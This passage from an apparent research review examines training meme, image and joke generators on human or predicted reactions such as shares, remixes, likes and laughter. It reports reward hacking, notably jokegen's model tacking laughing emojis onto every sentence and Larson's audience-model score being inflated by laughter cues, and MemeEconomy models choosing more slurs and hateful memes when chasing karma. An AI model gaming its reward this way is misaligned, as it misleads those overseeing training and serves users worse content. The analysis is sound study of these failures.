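| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 2.39 | 2.91 | 2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.70 | 3.21 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 3.25 | 2.88 |
| HUMOR, reasoning training only | 2.68 | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| HUMOR, with reinforcement learning | 2.83 | 3.55 | 2.79 |

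HUMOR brought a small model level with two much larger commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced. Learning to reason about templates accounted for 0.29 of the total 0.44 gain in humour. Reinforcement learning added only 0.15 and lowered originality by 0.11. Each rater scored just three to five memes per system. If every rater saw the same five memes, a single caption rated 0.75 higher would account for the whole gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers also rewarded good reasoning in the same run, which may explain some of that gain.

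The raters did not score real memes alongside these, but Gemini 2.5 Pro included real memes in its ranking. It put them first and HUMOR's reasoning-only version second, ahead of versions trained with other reasoning methods. When nine people ranked a small sample, their order was similar to Gemini's (a correlation of 0.72).

HUMOR often failed by taking keywords literally. One template shows a plain cloud in a blue sky, and its human author joked about expecting more than "just a cloud". When the request mentioned technology and cloud storage, HUMOR wrote "Your data is in the cloud".

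### What the guarantee of improvement covers

The abstract promises "a theoretical guarantee for monotonic improvement", which would mean that training never makes the memes less funny as long as the generator stays close to its starting behaviour. Li and colleagues prove something weaker:

average humour after training ≥ average humour before training − √(KL divergence / 2)

Humour is scored from 0 to 1. If the KL divergence is 0.02, training can lower the average score by at most 0.1. The maximum drop is 0.5 at a divergence of 0.5, and the entire scale at a divergence of 2. The formula doesn't guarantee that training will raise the average.

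The argument that humour should rise needs further assumptions. Each template must have a single hidden scale of humour, and the chance that people prefer one caption to another must depend only on the gap between them on that scale. The single-scale assumption fails when two audiences find different captions funny. The reward model must also rank captions correctly, which requires enough varied pairs from each template and enough flexibility to fit them. In the constructed pairs, the meme the researchers consider worse must also be the one people would have judged worse.

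The limit on damage depends on almost none of this, because it follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that two probability distributions with a small KL divergence give similar probabilities to every set of outcomes. If the probabilities barely change, the average of anything measured from 0 to 1 can barely change either. The same limit would therefore hold for a generator trained on random scores, and it applies equally to gains and losses. Whether the memes get funnier depends on the quality of the reward model, which only experiments can establish.

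### Memes by people, by a model and by both together

Always labelling the real meme as the winner in a training pair means assuming that people are funnier than the model. Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) tested something close to that assumption in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*. They describe three groups of 50 participants, but the third was GPT-4o working alone. People in the first group captioned popular meme images on their own, while those in the second could ask GPT-4o for ideas in a chat window. Each person captioned three images, one each about work, food and sports, with up to five minutes to think of ideas for each, and then chose their favourites. GPT-4o captioned the same images on the same topics.

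The researchers took 150 memes from each condition, and a new group of 98 people each rated a random 50 for humour, creativity and shareability (how likely the rater would be to share them). On average, memes made by GPT-4o alone scored higher than those made by people alone on all three measures. They also scored higher than memes people made with GPT-4o on humour and creativity, but their lead on shareability was not statistically significant. People with access to GPT-4o came up with more ideas and reported less effort than people working alone, but raters liked their memes no better. The differences came mainly from memes about work, and the three conditions did not differ significantly on food or sports.

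People working alone, however, made most of the four funniest memes and two of the four most creative. People working with GPT-4o made the other two most creative memes and two of the four most shareable. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model is good at appealing to broad tastes, while people's personal experience produces the funniest individual memes. That may be right, but four memes out of 450 are weak evidence. If the three conditions were equally good, the two groups that included people would produce all of the top four about 20% of the time by chance.

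Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Suppose one generator always writes captions that score 60 out of 100, while another writes captions that score 50 but reaches 95 once in every 20 attempts. The second averages about 52, so training would favour the first. Someone running a meme page who posts only the best captions would prefer the second. Training on share counts might favour the second too, since a few memes usually collect most of the shares, but preference pairs don't record how much better the preferred caption was.

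This study compared GPT-4o with paid volunteers who had a few minutes per image, and fewer than half of those with the chat window used it more than once. The real memes in HUMOR's data had at least been included in a public collection, so the assumption that they are better than generated memes is safer. That assumption would be much riskier for a developer whose human examples were ordinary users' posts.

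### Whether people share what they say they would share

Wu and colleagues did not post the memes to see whether people would share them. Research on news suggests that people's stated intentions partly predict what gets shared. In *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 993 Americans which headlines they would consider sharing, then counted how often Twitter users had shared the same headlines. Across 67 headlines, stated willingness had a correlation of 0.44 with the logarithm of the number of shares, accounting for about 19% of the variation. When the percentage of people willing to share a headline was 20 points higher, the headline had about ten times as many shares on Twitter.

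Mosleh and colleagues made their comparison across headlines, so they can't tell whether the individuals who said they would share a headline actually did. Their headlines also differed from one another far more than two captions on the same template do. Rated shareability is therefore probably a fair guide to which memes will do well in general, but a weaker one to which of two similar captions to prefer.

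People do less well when asked to predict what others will spread. In *Understanding Image Virality* (Deza and Parikh, 2015), participants tried to tell the 250 most viral of about 10,000 Reddit images from the 250 least viral. They were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a harder test with pairs of images, people scored 60.1% and a model that used visual attributes scored 68.1%.

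Later classifiers improved on this. *Dissecting the Meme Magic* (2021) reports one that would score a viral meme above one that people did not re-share about 87% of the time. A developer could use such a classifier as a reward model, although its creators used it only to study virality. Doing so would risk reward hacking, because the features that distinguished viral memes included close-ups, characters and strong emotion, all of which a generator could add without improving the joke.

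The developer would also have to decide which count to predict. Deza and Parikh wanted to separate images that people merely upvote from those they keep posting again, so they defined virality as:

(score ÷ average score in that category that hour) × log(number of posts ÷ average number of posts)

The score is upvotes minus downvotes, and dividing it by the hourly average partly corrects for exposure. Virality defined this way had a correlation of −0.02 with upvotes, partly because the formula's logarithm is negative for any image posted fewer times than the average of 6.7, so extra upvotes lower that image's virality. But being upvoted is also different from being reposted. A photograph of the physicist Peter Higgs did about as well as Grumpy Cat relative to other posts at the time, but users kept reposting the cat.

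Upvotes are also a weaker signal when voters can see the running total, because an answer that gets ahead early may attract more votes just for being ahead. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), a study of the Japanese joke game *oogiri*, raises this concern about Bokete, a site where users see each answer's votes before adding their own. The study also uses data from a second site, Oogiri-Chaya, whose design prevents this effect.

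### Offensive memes in the data

A generator trained on popular memes can learn to reproduce the prejudice in them. In *Dank Learning*, Peirson and Tolunay (2018) trained an early neural meme generator on about 400,000 captions from a meme website, and noted that the data leaned towards expletive, racist and sexist memes. Training it to imitate those captions would tend to make it reproduce such content, but they did not measure how often it did. They also did not say that they chose captions by popularity. Weighting the captions by shares could reduce or worsen the problem, depending on which memes the site's users shared.

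Li and colleagues tried to remove such material before training. They asked a commercial model to interpret each meme and dropped any that it refused to discuss or flagged as unsafe. A second model then classified 3.3% of HUMOR's output as high-risk. Users could still steer the generator towards the kind of material the filter had removed. In one case, a user's tags included "hate" and "historical irony", and HUMOR combined a highly controversial political figure with a modern gender movement.

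Pursuing upvotes can also push a model towards offensive memes, even when the upvotes are simulated. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as investors, choosing an existing meme and a Reddit community to post it in. The models earned karma, Reddit's measure of net upvotes, under rules that the researchers based on real engagement. Some of the memes contained slurs, mocked people's disability or religion, presented false claims as fact, or called for violence.

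When the models had to earn enough karma to stay in the game, all ten chose these harmful memes more often, with an average increase of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The researchers had given harmful memes the highest base karma in 70% of cases, so the experiment is not evidence that such memes do best on Reddit. But they did not tell the models about this rule, and their instructions warned that moderators might remove harmful posts. Because the shift appeared from the first round, Sakib and colleagues think the models already associated edgy content with high karma.

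Outside the game, the models classified 81 of 92 of the memes as harmful, but when prompted to earn karma, they flagged only 49 of the same memes. A developer who rewards a generator for shares therefore can't rely on the model's ability to detect offensive content, and would probably need a separate safety reward like the one Han and colleagues used at Meta.

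## Image reuse on Picsart as a reward

Picsart is an app and website for editing pictures. Its users search for images that others have posted and build them into their own edits, and Picsart calls each such reuse a remix. Remixes provide preference data from ordinary editing, whereas HUMOR's meme ratings came from people answering a researcher's question. Isajanyan and colleagues, who work in Picsart's research group, trained a reward model called Social Reward on remixes and used it to tune an image generator. Their work appears to be the closest published precedent for learning from shares.

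Users who remix an image, like users who share one, have chosen someone else's content unprompted. Remixing takes more effort than sharing, so people are probably less likely to do it with content they dislike. But remix counts also reflect how useful an image is as raw material. The Picsart prompts are more often for backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion than those in other collections, and one is for a round golden frame on a black background. Among memes, a reward like this would probably favour a good blank template over a funny finished meme.

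### How remixes became preference pairs

Isajanyan and colleagues ranked generated images by how many remixes they received over ten months and labelled the top 1% positive. They also labelled an image positive if any of 174 influencers had remixed it. The influencers were users with a large following who posted often and whose posts attracted many remixes.

Negatives were harder to find, because most images had no remixes and some of those had few views. For the prompts behind the positives, the researchers counted the views each remixed image received before its first remix, and set a threshold at the 99th percentile of those counts. If 99% of the remixed images had their first remix within 500 views, for example, the researchers would count an image with 800 views and no remixes as a negative. They would discard one with 200 views and no remixes, since it may not have had enough views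 to be remixed. Han and colleagues, by contrast, treated every chatbot reply without a heart as a negative.

Each training example contains a prompt and two images made from it, one popular and one unpopular. All the images appeared under the same public Picsart profile, so differences in follower count can't explain why one did better. Memes on an ordinary social network usually come from many accounts, so someone collecting them would need to compare memes posted by the same account.

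The control for exposure is weaker. The researchers ranked positives by number of remixes, not by remixes per view, so an image that the site kept showing had more chances to reach the top 1%. They chose negatives with a similar exposure time, but two images can spend the same month on a site and get very different numbers of views. *ViCo* (2023) describes another correction, for a system that writes comments on videos. The number of likes a comment gets depends on how soon after the video someone posts it, so the method removes the effect of timing before forming preference pairs.

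The finished Picsart dataset has 1.7 million images, 3 million pairs and 104,000 prompts, and draws on the behaviour of 1.5 million users. Pick-a-Pic, an earlier collection in which people chose between images generated from their own prompts, has 615,000 pairs from about 6,400 users. The datasets behind two other reward models rely on professional annotators, 57 for HPS v2 and 24 for ImageReward.

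### The reward model

Social Reward starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a text and an image into vectors, or lists of numbers. CLIP places the two vectors close together when the text describes the image. The researchers retrained its last few layers so that closeness would predict popularity instead, using a formula called the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, D(prompt, popular image) − D(prompt, unpopular image) + α)

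D is the squared distance between two vectors, and α is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose α is 0.2, the popular image is at a squared distance of 1.4 from the prompt, and the unpopular one is at 1.3. The loss is 0.3, and training reduces it by moving the popular image closer to the prompt and the unpopular one further away. Once the popular image is closer by at least 0.2, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The Bradley-Terry formula has no such cut-off, so training with it keeps widening the gap between images that the model already ranks correctly.

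On prompts it had not seen in training, Social Reward picked the more popular image 69.7% of the time. When the researchers trained it to label single images as popular or unpopular instead, accuracy was 67.0%, and a variant designed for noisy implicit feedback reached 65.9%. On the same test, PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored 62.6%, ImageReward 60.5% and HPS v2 59.4%. Social Reward's lead is partly due to its being the only one of these models trained on Picsart data.

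A small user study removed some of that advantage. The researchers generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts from PickScore's test set and took the image each reward model scored highest. Popular Picsart creators then judged which of the two images was more likely to become popular on the site. They chose Social Reward's image 52% of the time and PickScore's 31%, and called the other 17% a tie. These creators were predicting popularity rather than remixing images, and they resemble the influencers whose choices had helped to label the training data. Their choices are good evidence that Social Reward learned what prominent Picsart users expect to do well, but weaker evidence about other users.

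The original CLIP, which measures only how well an image matches its prompt, scored the more popular Picsart image higher 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. On Pick-a-Pic, it matched users' choices 60.8% of the time. The difference makes sense because Pick-a-Pic users judged images they had requested, while a Picsart user who remixes another person's image did not request it. People who share a generated meme didn't request it either, so their shares don't show whether the generator did what its user wanted.

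### What the tuned generator gained and lost

Isajanyan and colleagues used Social Reward to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1, a downloadable image generator, without reinforcement learning. They scored a million images that Picsart users had generated and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring image for each prompt. They added a made-up marker word to the prompts of the low-scoring images so that the generator would associate it with unpopular results. When the generator is used, the marker serves as a negative prompt, which steers it away from such results. About half of the 330,000 training images came from LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. Including these images helps keep the generator from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

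The researchers then generated images with the original and tuned models and scored them with six automatic judges. The table shows how often the tuned model's images scored higher, both on prompts from Picsart users and on general prompts from Stable Diffusion users.

| Judge | Picsart prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Social Reward | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 73.8% | 71.2% |
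| HPS v2 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| ImageReward | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| PickScore | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| CLIP (agreement with the prompt) | 43.0% | 43.8% |

Tuning lowered prompt agreement more often than it raised it, though usually only slightly. The average CLIP score fell from 0.260 to 0.256 on Picsart prompts and from 0.280 to 0.278 on general ones. The researchers suggest that users will accept a poorer match to the prompt if the image is better for editing. The reward itself may be enough to explain the drop, since it is based on remixers' choices, ignores the prompt, and so doesn't train the generator to follow the prompt closely.

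A loss this small would hardly matter to someone who wants a pretty background, but it could matter more in a meme, where the joke often depends on one detail. If a user asks for a cat filing its tax return and gets a charming cat beside a pile of paper, strangers may share the picture more, but the joke is lost. A developer training on shares would probably need a separate reward for following the request.

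### Whether anyone remixed the new images

The researchers report no remix counts for images from the tuned generator. They could have collected them, since the company runs the platform, but their evidence goes no further than the scores in the table. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such scores are common in this field because an image, unlike a maths problem, has no correct answer to check, so many researchers rely on models as judges.

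If Social Reward is right 69.7% of the time whichever image it prefers, the tuned model's image would really be the more popular one in roughly 60% of comparisons, not the headline 75.6% (0.756 × 0.697 + 0.244 × 0.303). The true share is probably lower still. Social Reward reached 69.7% on pairs that set an image from the top 1% or an influencer's choice against one that nobody had remixed, and two images from closely related generators are harder to tell apart. The generator had also learned from Social Reward's choices, including its mistakes.

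The other scoring models' results are somewhat reassuring because the generator was not trained to raise their scores. But Social Reward, PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score all build on CLIP, so they may share some of its weaknesses. The researchers compared only the original and tuned models, without a third version trained on randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Social Reward rather than the added web images or the negative prompt.

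### Minority taste

The labelling rule leaves out images with modest success. For example, an image that 20 fantasy gamers loved and remixed has too many remixes to be a negative and too few to be in the top 1%, so it is excluded from the training data unless an influencer also used it. The rule also drops prompts without a single hit, so the reward model gets no examples from subjects that only a small group cares about. It will still score images on those subjects, but based on what succeeded in other subjects.

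Variety among the positive images for each prompt is also limited. Positives make up 8% of the images, or about 136,000 across 104,000 prompts, an average of 1.3 per prompt. In the caption contest, training on many different winners for each cartoon seemed to keep the model's jokes varied. The Picsart researchers did not report whether the tuned generator's images became more alike.

Active users also have more influence. The most active 10% of Picsart users made about 40% of the remixes, while the least active half made about 30%, so the average user in the top tenth had nearly seven times the influence of the average user in the bottom half. Influencers had even more, because a single remix from one of 174 people counted as much as a place in the top 1%. An influencer with unusual taste could therefore give a niche image the same standing. But most influencers probably have tastes close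 to the majority's, since the company defines them partly by how many remixes they attract.

Nobody seems to have audited Social Reward for bias, but Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several other image reward models in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They left the generators unchanged and raised each image's reward by adjusting the random noise it starts from. In one test, the prompts described people without mentioning race or gender. After the adjustment with ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people showed White people, according to an automatic classifier. In a separate test with prompts that specified gender, using PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

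Those reward models learned from annotators or Pick-a-Pic users, not from remixes, so the figures don't apply to Picsart. But they show that a score meant to capture general preference can change who appears in a picture even when the user hasn't asked for that change. A meme generator trained on shares could likewise come to favour the faces and settings that the largest group of sharers prefers.

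### Likes as a reward for images

In *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with Twitter likes. The team, which included researchers at Adobe, collected 168 million tweets from 10,135 company accounts. Of these tweets, 28.5 million contained images or other media. The researchers collected only likes, although Twitter also provided retweet counts, a direct record of shares. They compared each tweet's likes with those of other tweets from the same account, which corrects for much of the difference in follower counts between accounts.

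PickScore's ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with these likes. The researchers therefore trained their own predictor, EngageNet, which reached 0.62. When they withheld the company's name and the posting date, the correlation fell to 0.45, so EngageNet had relied partly on who posted an image and when, which a generator can't change.

They then used the likes to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older version of the generator in the Picsart study. Fine-tuning on highly liked images raised predicted engagement by 9% to 11%, depending on how popular the original tweets had been. Reinforcement learning with EngageNet as the reward raised it by only 3% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's aesthetic scores fell from about 5.2 to 4.8, and its images began to show persuasion techniques from marketing, such as appeals to social identity, that ordinary photographs lack.

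These gains are also predictions, since a version of EngageNet scored the new images and the researchers did not post them to see how many likes they would get. An earlier paper, *Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023), gives reason for caution because it found that fine-tuning on high-performing images made Stable Diffusion worse and that reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers changed both the data and the predictor between the two papers, so it is hard to say why the result reversed. A test with real likes could have shown which method works.

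The 2025 paper also describes a method that doesn't require training the generator. For each caption from a tweet with few likes, the researchers looked for a similar caption from a highly liked tweet and used that as the prompt instead. For example, a prompt for a plain living room might become one for a living room with large windows. This raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's predicted engagement by 13%, slightly more than fine-tuning did on the same set of tweets. However, this method also makes the picture match the user's original request somewhat less closely.

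### Behavioural rewards for video

Kuaishou, the video company behind Keye-VL, has tested generated videos on real users. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a person's interests and produces video advertisements to match. It makes most videos in advance because generating one takes far longer than a user will wait.

The main reward comes from clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Such reactions are rare and arrive late, so the company adds estimates from the models that already rank videos on its platform. The reward also includes penalties, which keep the system from chasing reactions at any cost:

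reward = user feedback − λ₁ × max(0, τ₁ − interest match) − λ₂ × max(0, τ₂ − video quality)

The two τ values are minimum standards. A video that meets both receives no penalty, and exceeding them adds no reward. If the quality standard is 0.8, a video scores 0.7 and λ₂ is 5, the penalty is 0.5. Training adjusts the λ values according to how far the videos fall short. For the part of the system that makes the videos, the researchers set both standards above the model's average score before reinforcement learning. A meme developer could likewise set a minimum for agreement with the user's request, which a meme must meet before its shares count in full.

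In a live test, the full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong existing recommender. An improved recommender without generated videos earned 0.90% more, so generation accounts for about half of the gain. This is better evidence than a score from a reward model because real people responded to the videos, though the company measured revenue rather than enjoyment. Cheng and colleagues also kept the user-feedback reward in every version they compared, so their results don't separate the gain from learning from reactions from the gain from matching videos to people's interests.

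Apps whose feeds contain only AI-generated videos seem like the natural place to train on remixes. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) listed views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals the company might use to rank videos in Sora, an app it had withdrawn by late April 2026. OpenAI also said it favoured videos likely to inspire users to make their own and did not optimise for time spent in the feed. These statements are about which videos people saw, not how OpenAI trained the generator.

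Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a similar feed, where users can remix a video or send it to friends. On its help page for remixing, Meta invites users to give a thumbs up or thumbs down to how its AI completed a remix, and says it uses interactions with its AIs to improve them. In a separate statement, Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features as training data and mentions human ratings among the labels it may apply. These statements come close to describing training on reactions, but Meta doesn't say whether it uses remix or share counts as a reward.

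### Consent

Someone who remixes a picture to make another may not know that the choice could train a model. In a footnote, Isajanyan and colleagues state that Picsart processes data with users' consent, complies with European and Californian privacy law, and lets people opt out of certain uses. They don't say whether users knew about this use or could opt out of it. Khurana and colleagues used total likes on public company tweets and collected no information about individual users. This protects privacy, but someone who liked a tweet in 2010 could hardly have agreed to help train an image generator.

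Companies have begun to write such uses into their policies. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers the prompts people give its AI, the responses they receive and the feedback they leave. It also covers information other people give the AI about a user, including messages the user may have shared. Training on memes from private chats would raise the same consent problem, because each share also reveals something about the recipient, who may never have agreed to it.

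## Rewarding models for laughter

People who laugh at a joke usually find it funny, whereas people who remix a picture may only need a background. Laughter is therefore an attractive reward for a model meant to amuse people, if developers can record enough of it. Early researchers filmed people's faces and counted how often they typed "ha". Recent projects mostly use a second model to predict laughter or grade jokes. Predicting laughter costs developers almost nothing, but the model in training can then earn rewards for jokes that the predictor rates highly even if people don't find them funny.

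### Early experiments with smiles and typed laughter

The first attempts date from 2018 to 2020 and used models far weaker than today's. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) worked with Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. Twenty-eight people viewed a total of 334 sketches in front of a webcam, while software measured how amused, contented, sad or focused they looked compared with their own average expression. The researchers then trained a second network to steer Sketch RNN towards sketches that make people smile. In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times (62% to 38%).

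Some of the smiles had nothing to do with the drawings. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. The reward still worked, perhaps because these smiles were spread across good and bad sketches alike. The sketches also had plenty of room for improvement, since many of the original ones meant to show a rhinoceros didn't look like one.

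Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, counted every "ha" in people's replies to chatbots. They combined the count with other supposed signs of a good conversation, such as positive emotion and the chatbot asking questions, and trained chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges. Without a KL penalty to keep it close to ordinary language, a chatbot learned to ask a question in every message and to fill each message to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots became polite, cheerful and supportive. But people hardly ever typed a laugh, so laughter alone gave a model little to learn from. Of eight chatbots each trained on a single reward, the one trained on laughter got the second-lowest quality rating, although the ratings were too imprecise to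 separate most of the eight.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, a follow-up with about three times as much data, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) found that their new chatbots drew more laughter and positive emotion from people than the original did. Yet people rated the conversations lower. Five ratings, each out of 7, added up to 16.0 for the original and 12.2 for the better of the two main retrained versions. The largest drop was in variety, from 4.05 to 2.65. The researchers suspect that the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of replies that earned good reactions in the training data. A reward that counts each reaction separately doesn't account for a reply becoming less charming when it is repeated.

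### Predicting whether an audience would laugh

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) uses a language model instead of people as the audience. Two other models chat about an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or fixing a spreadsheet. One is the model in training, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. The other follows a schedule that makes it joke, tease, complain or point out something odd on certain turns. The model in training has instructions to reply naturally in a sentence or two, but none to be funny.

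After each reply, the audience model reads the conversation and continues it as the partner. Larson doesn't need it to write anything, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The humour score depends on the total probability that the continuation starts with laughter:

humour score = (L + 18.4) / 18.4, or 0 if L is below −18.4

L is the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. The score is 0 when the chance of laughter is one in 100 million or less, and 1 when laughter is certain. In the first training run, L averaged about −14.3, or a chance of roughly one in 1.6 million. The reward therefore compares replies to which the audience model assigns almost no chance of laughter. This can still be useful if funnier replies raise the probability, but a small cue in the text can also have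 an enormous effect.

### How to raise the score without a joke

Larson tested this by adding laughter to replies from 500 saved conversations. Ending a reply with "Haha!" raised the laughter score by an average of 6.36 nats. That multiplies the predicted chance of laughter by about 580, which would raise a chance of 0.01% to nearly 6%. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats, while "Nice!" added 1.19 and "Okay." had almost no effect, so the audience model's score depended mainly on laughter and only a little on general cheerfulness.

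The partner's laughter also raised the score. Since the audience model continues the conversation as the partner, a partner who has already laughed seems likely to laugh again, whatever the other model has just written. Larson scored the same conversations with and without the partner's laughter. On turns that followed a partner's laugh, keeping the laughter in raised the humour score by 0.102, which makes laughter about 6.6 times as likely. The partner may have been laughing at a good joke, but that laugh also raises the score of the next reply, even a dull one. A meme posted in a chat where everyone is already laughing could benefit in the same way.

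Larson's first fix removed laughter from the trained model's own messages before the audience model read them. This left the partner's laughter in place, so the second version removed laughter from everyone's messages. Both versions edit only the copy used for scoring, so the model can still write "haha" when it suits the conversation.

The second repair works for cues on its list. Eight of them, including "lol" and "Haha!", each added 5.3 to 7.5 nats before the repair and almost nothing after it. But three emojis and the emoticon "xD", which were missing from the list, still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, enough to make laughter 80 to 270 times as likely. The word "laughs" in brackets still added 2.06 nats, although the same word between asterisks added almost nothing. Larson could add these cues to the list, but people keep inventing new ways to type a laugh.

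In all of these tests, Larson wrote the laughter into the replies, and there is no sign that the trained model learned to use laughter to raise its reward. In about 150,000 replies from training and evaluation, the most common of the four missing cues appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies. This may be partly because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces. A model that almost never writes "xD" in an office conversation has few chances to be rewarded for it.

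### Surprise without sense

Larson built a separate measure of humour, based on the idea that a good joke is unexpected but still makes sense. A model predicted an ordinary reply, then one with a twist. Another model turned both predictions and the actual reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. To pass, the actual reply had to be far from the ordinary prediction but closer to the one with a twist.

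Larson tested this measure on 50 witty replies and on 50 real replies with their words in random order. It passed 12 of the witty replies and 13 of the scrambled ones. A scrambled reply is unlike an ordinary one, and because its words are still on topic, it may also be close to the prediction with a twist.

A second check scored each reply's fluency by the probability a chat model gave to its words. On this set, it separated real replies from scrambled ones perfectly. But when Larson combined the two checks, they also rejected some witty replies and failed broader tests, so neither became part of the training reward. Jokes are hard to filter this way because a good punchline is itself somewhat improbable.

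Lange found a similar weakness in a judge trained on people's ratings of edited headlines. One edit changed a headline about migration and Florida politics to refer to "tree politics". The judge predicted a funniness score of 2.94 out of 3, but people rated it 0.4. In another edited headline, Donald Trump pressed a button on his desk and a butler brought him a comb instead of a Coke. The judge predicted 0.23, but people rated it 2.6. The comb is the less surprising change, but readers can connect it to Trump's hair. A meme generator trained to be surprising could likewise fill its captions with random nouns.

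### What training on predicted laughter changed

Larson trained the model in three successive runs, each continuing from the one before. The training reward combined predicted laughter with rewards for staying on topic and not repeating itself, and a penalty for formatting faults. For evaluation, Larson used a different formula:

combined score = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5 × T) × B

F is the fraction of replies that stay on topic, S measures self-repetition, and T is the average humour score. B is 1 if every reply passes the formatting checks. If any reply fails, for example by containing a Chinese character or text between asterisks, B is 0 and the whole conversation scores zero.

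The table shows how much each run improved on the original model. Larson repeated the final evaluation twice with new conversations.

| Evaluation | Humour's weight in training | Change in combined score | Change in humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.3 | +0.0593 | almost none |
| Second run | 0.6 | +0.0257 | +0.0032 |
| Final run | 0.6 | +0.0903 | +0.0092 |
| Final run, first repeat | 0.6 | +0.0951 | +0.0148 |
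| Final run, second repeat | 0.6 | +0.1092 | +0.0086 |

Before the final run, Larson registered a target: the humour score should rise by at least 0.015. All three evaluations fell short, one by only 0.0002, but all three were positive, so a small rise is probably real. A rise of 0.0092 makes predicted laughter about 18% more likely, while the target required about 32%. The second run's smaller gain almost vanished when Larson rescored its conversations with the partner's laughter removed.

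Humour contributed very little to the combined score. Raising T by 0.0092 in every conversation would add less than 0.005, out of a total gain of 0.0903. Most of the gain came from the model making fewer mistakes, which reduced the number of zero scores from 184 to 110 in 1,000 conversations. The original model's other conversations averaged about 0.80, so raising 74 conversations from zero to that average accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

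Noise in the audience model's scores may have made humour harder to learn. When Larson sent the model 200 requests at once, scores for the same conversation typically varied by 1.4 to 1.7 nats, eight to ten times the final run's average gain. Averaging over thousands of replies reduces this noise in an evaluation, but each training step compares conversations in groups of only eight. The noise may have been lower during training, because the system sent only 24 requests at a time.

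No human raters compared the trained model's humour with the original's, so the experiment can't show whether people would laugh more at the trained model. Larson did informally review some replies when choosing between the audience model and a judge trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings. Their rankings tended to differ, and Larson agreed more often with the audience model's. But this was one person's view of repetitive office chat, and in some pairs neither reply was funny.

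### Emojis in the jokegen project

In the jokegen project, a model learned to fake laughter during training. In *Jokegen*, Dantuluri describes collecting 200,000 tweets, about 10,000 hours of TikTok videos and hundreds of hours of stand-up comedy to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model first learned to imitate a filtered selection of this material. A smaller model then graded its jokes on qualities such as whether they used specific details and stuck to a single premise, and reinforcement learning trained Kimi K2 to write jokes that scored higher.

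A few hundred steps into this second stage, the model was ending every sentence with laughing emojis, which earned higher grades. The developer, who writes as sdan, then added a rule that gave zero to any joke containing laughter signals, hedging or commentary on itself. In *jokegen2-1t-rl*, the notes published with the model, sdan warns that without such a rule the model learns to attach something like "lmao" and an emoji to everything. Kimi K2 had probably seen many laughing emojis in the tweets, so this trick was much easier to find by chance than "xD" was for Larson's model.

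Giving a zero for every laughter signal stops the model from using emojis even where they belong, as they sometimes do in memes. Larson's method allows emojis but gives no credit for them, which seems better suited to memes. With either repair, the developer has to recognise the signal first.

The developer also ranked comments on thousands of TikTok videos by likes and used DPO to train the model to prefer the popular ones. This failed because the top comments were often nothing but laughing emojis, some with 50,000 likes. People who like such a comment are probably agreeing that the video is funny, so a model can learn little from their likes about how to write a joke. Comparing comments on the same video doesn't solve this, since the emojis get the most likes there too. Training a caption writer on share counts could have the same problem if people share a meme for its picture.

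Artificial preference pairs worked no better. GPT-4o-mini wrote a "funny" and an "unfunny" version of each item, but its funny versions were long and frantic, and the unfunny ones were often closer to good deadpan humour. HUMOR also used rewritten jokes but kept a real meme as the winner in each pair. Starting from something a person wrote seems safer than relying on a model to write both the good and the bad example.

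### Jokes written for GPT-4.1

An AI judge's preferences can mislead training even when the jokes contain no laughter cues. Larson cites a 2025 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, in which a small Qwen3 model wrote jokes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. When GPT-4.1 scored the jokes only on how funny they were, Qwen kept repeating classics. After the experimenter added points for originality, Qwen began writing absurd stories with an extra "bonus joke" at the end, and GPT-4.1 rated these stories highly.

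In another version, GPT-4.1 scored only humour but was told to consider originality. The reward rose steadily again, and several of the best-scoring jokes involved the devil scamming people. GPT-4.1 gave the top jokes 9 out of 10, but the experimenter found them much less funny. Nobody ran a formal comparison with human raters, so it is unknown how far GPT-4.1's scores were from human judgements.

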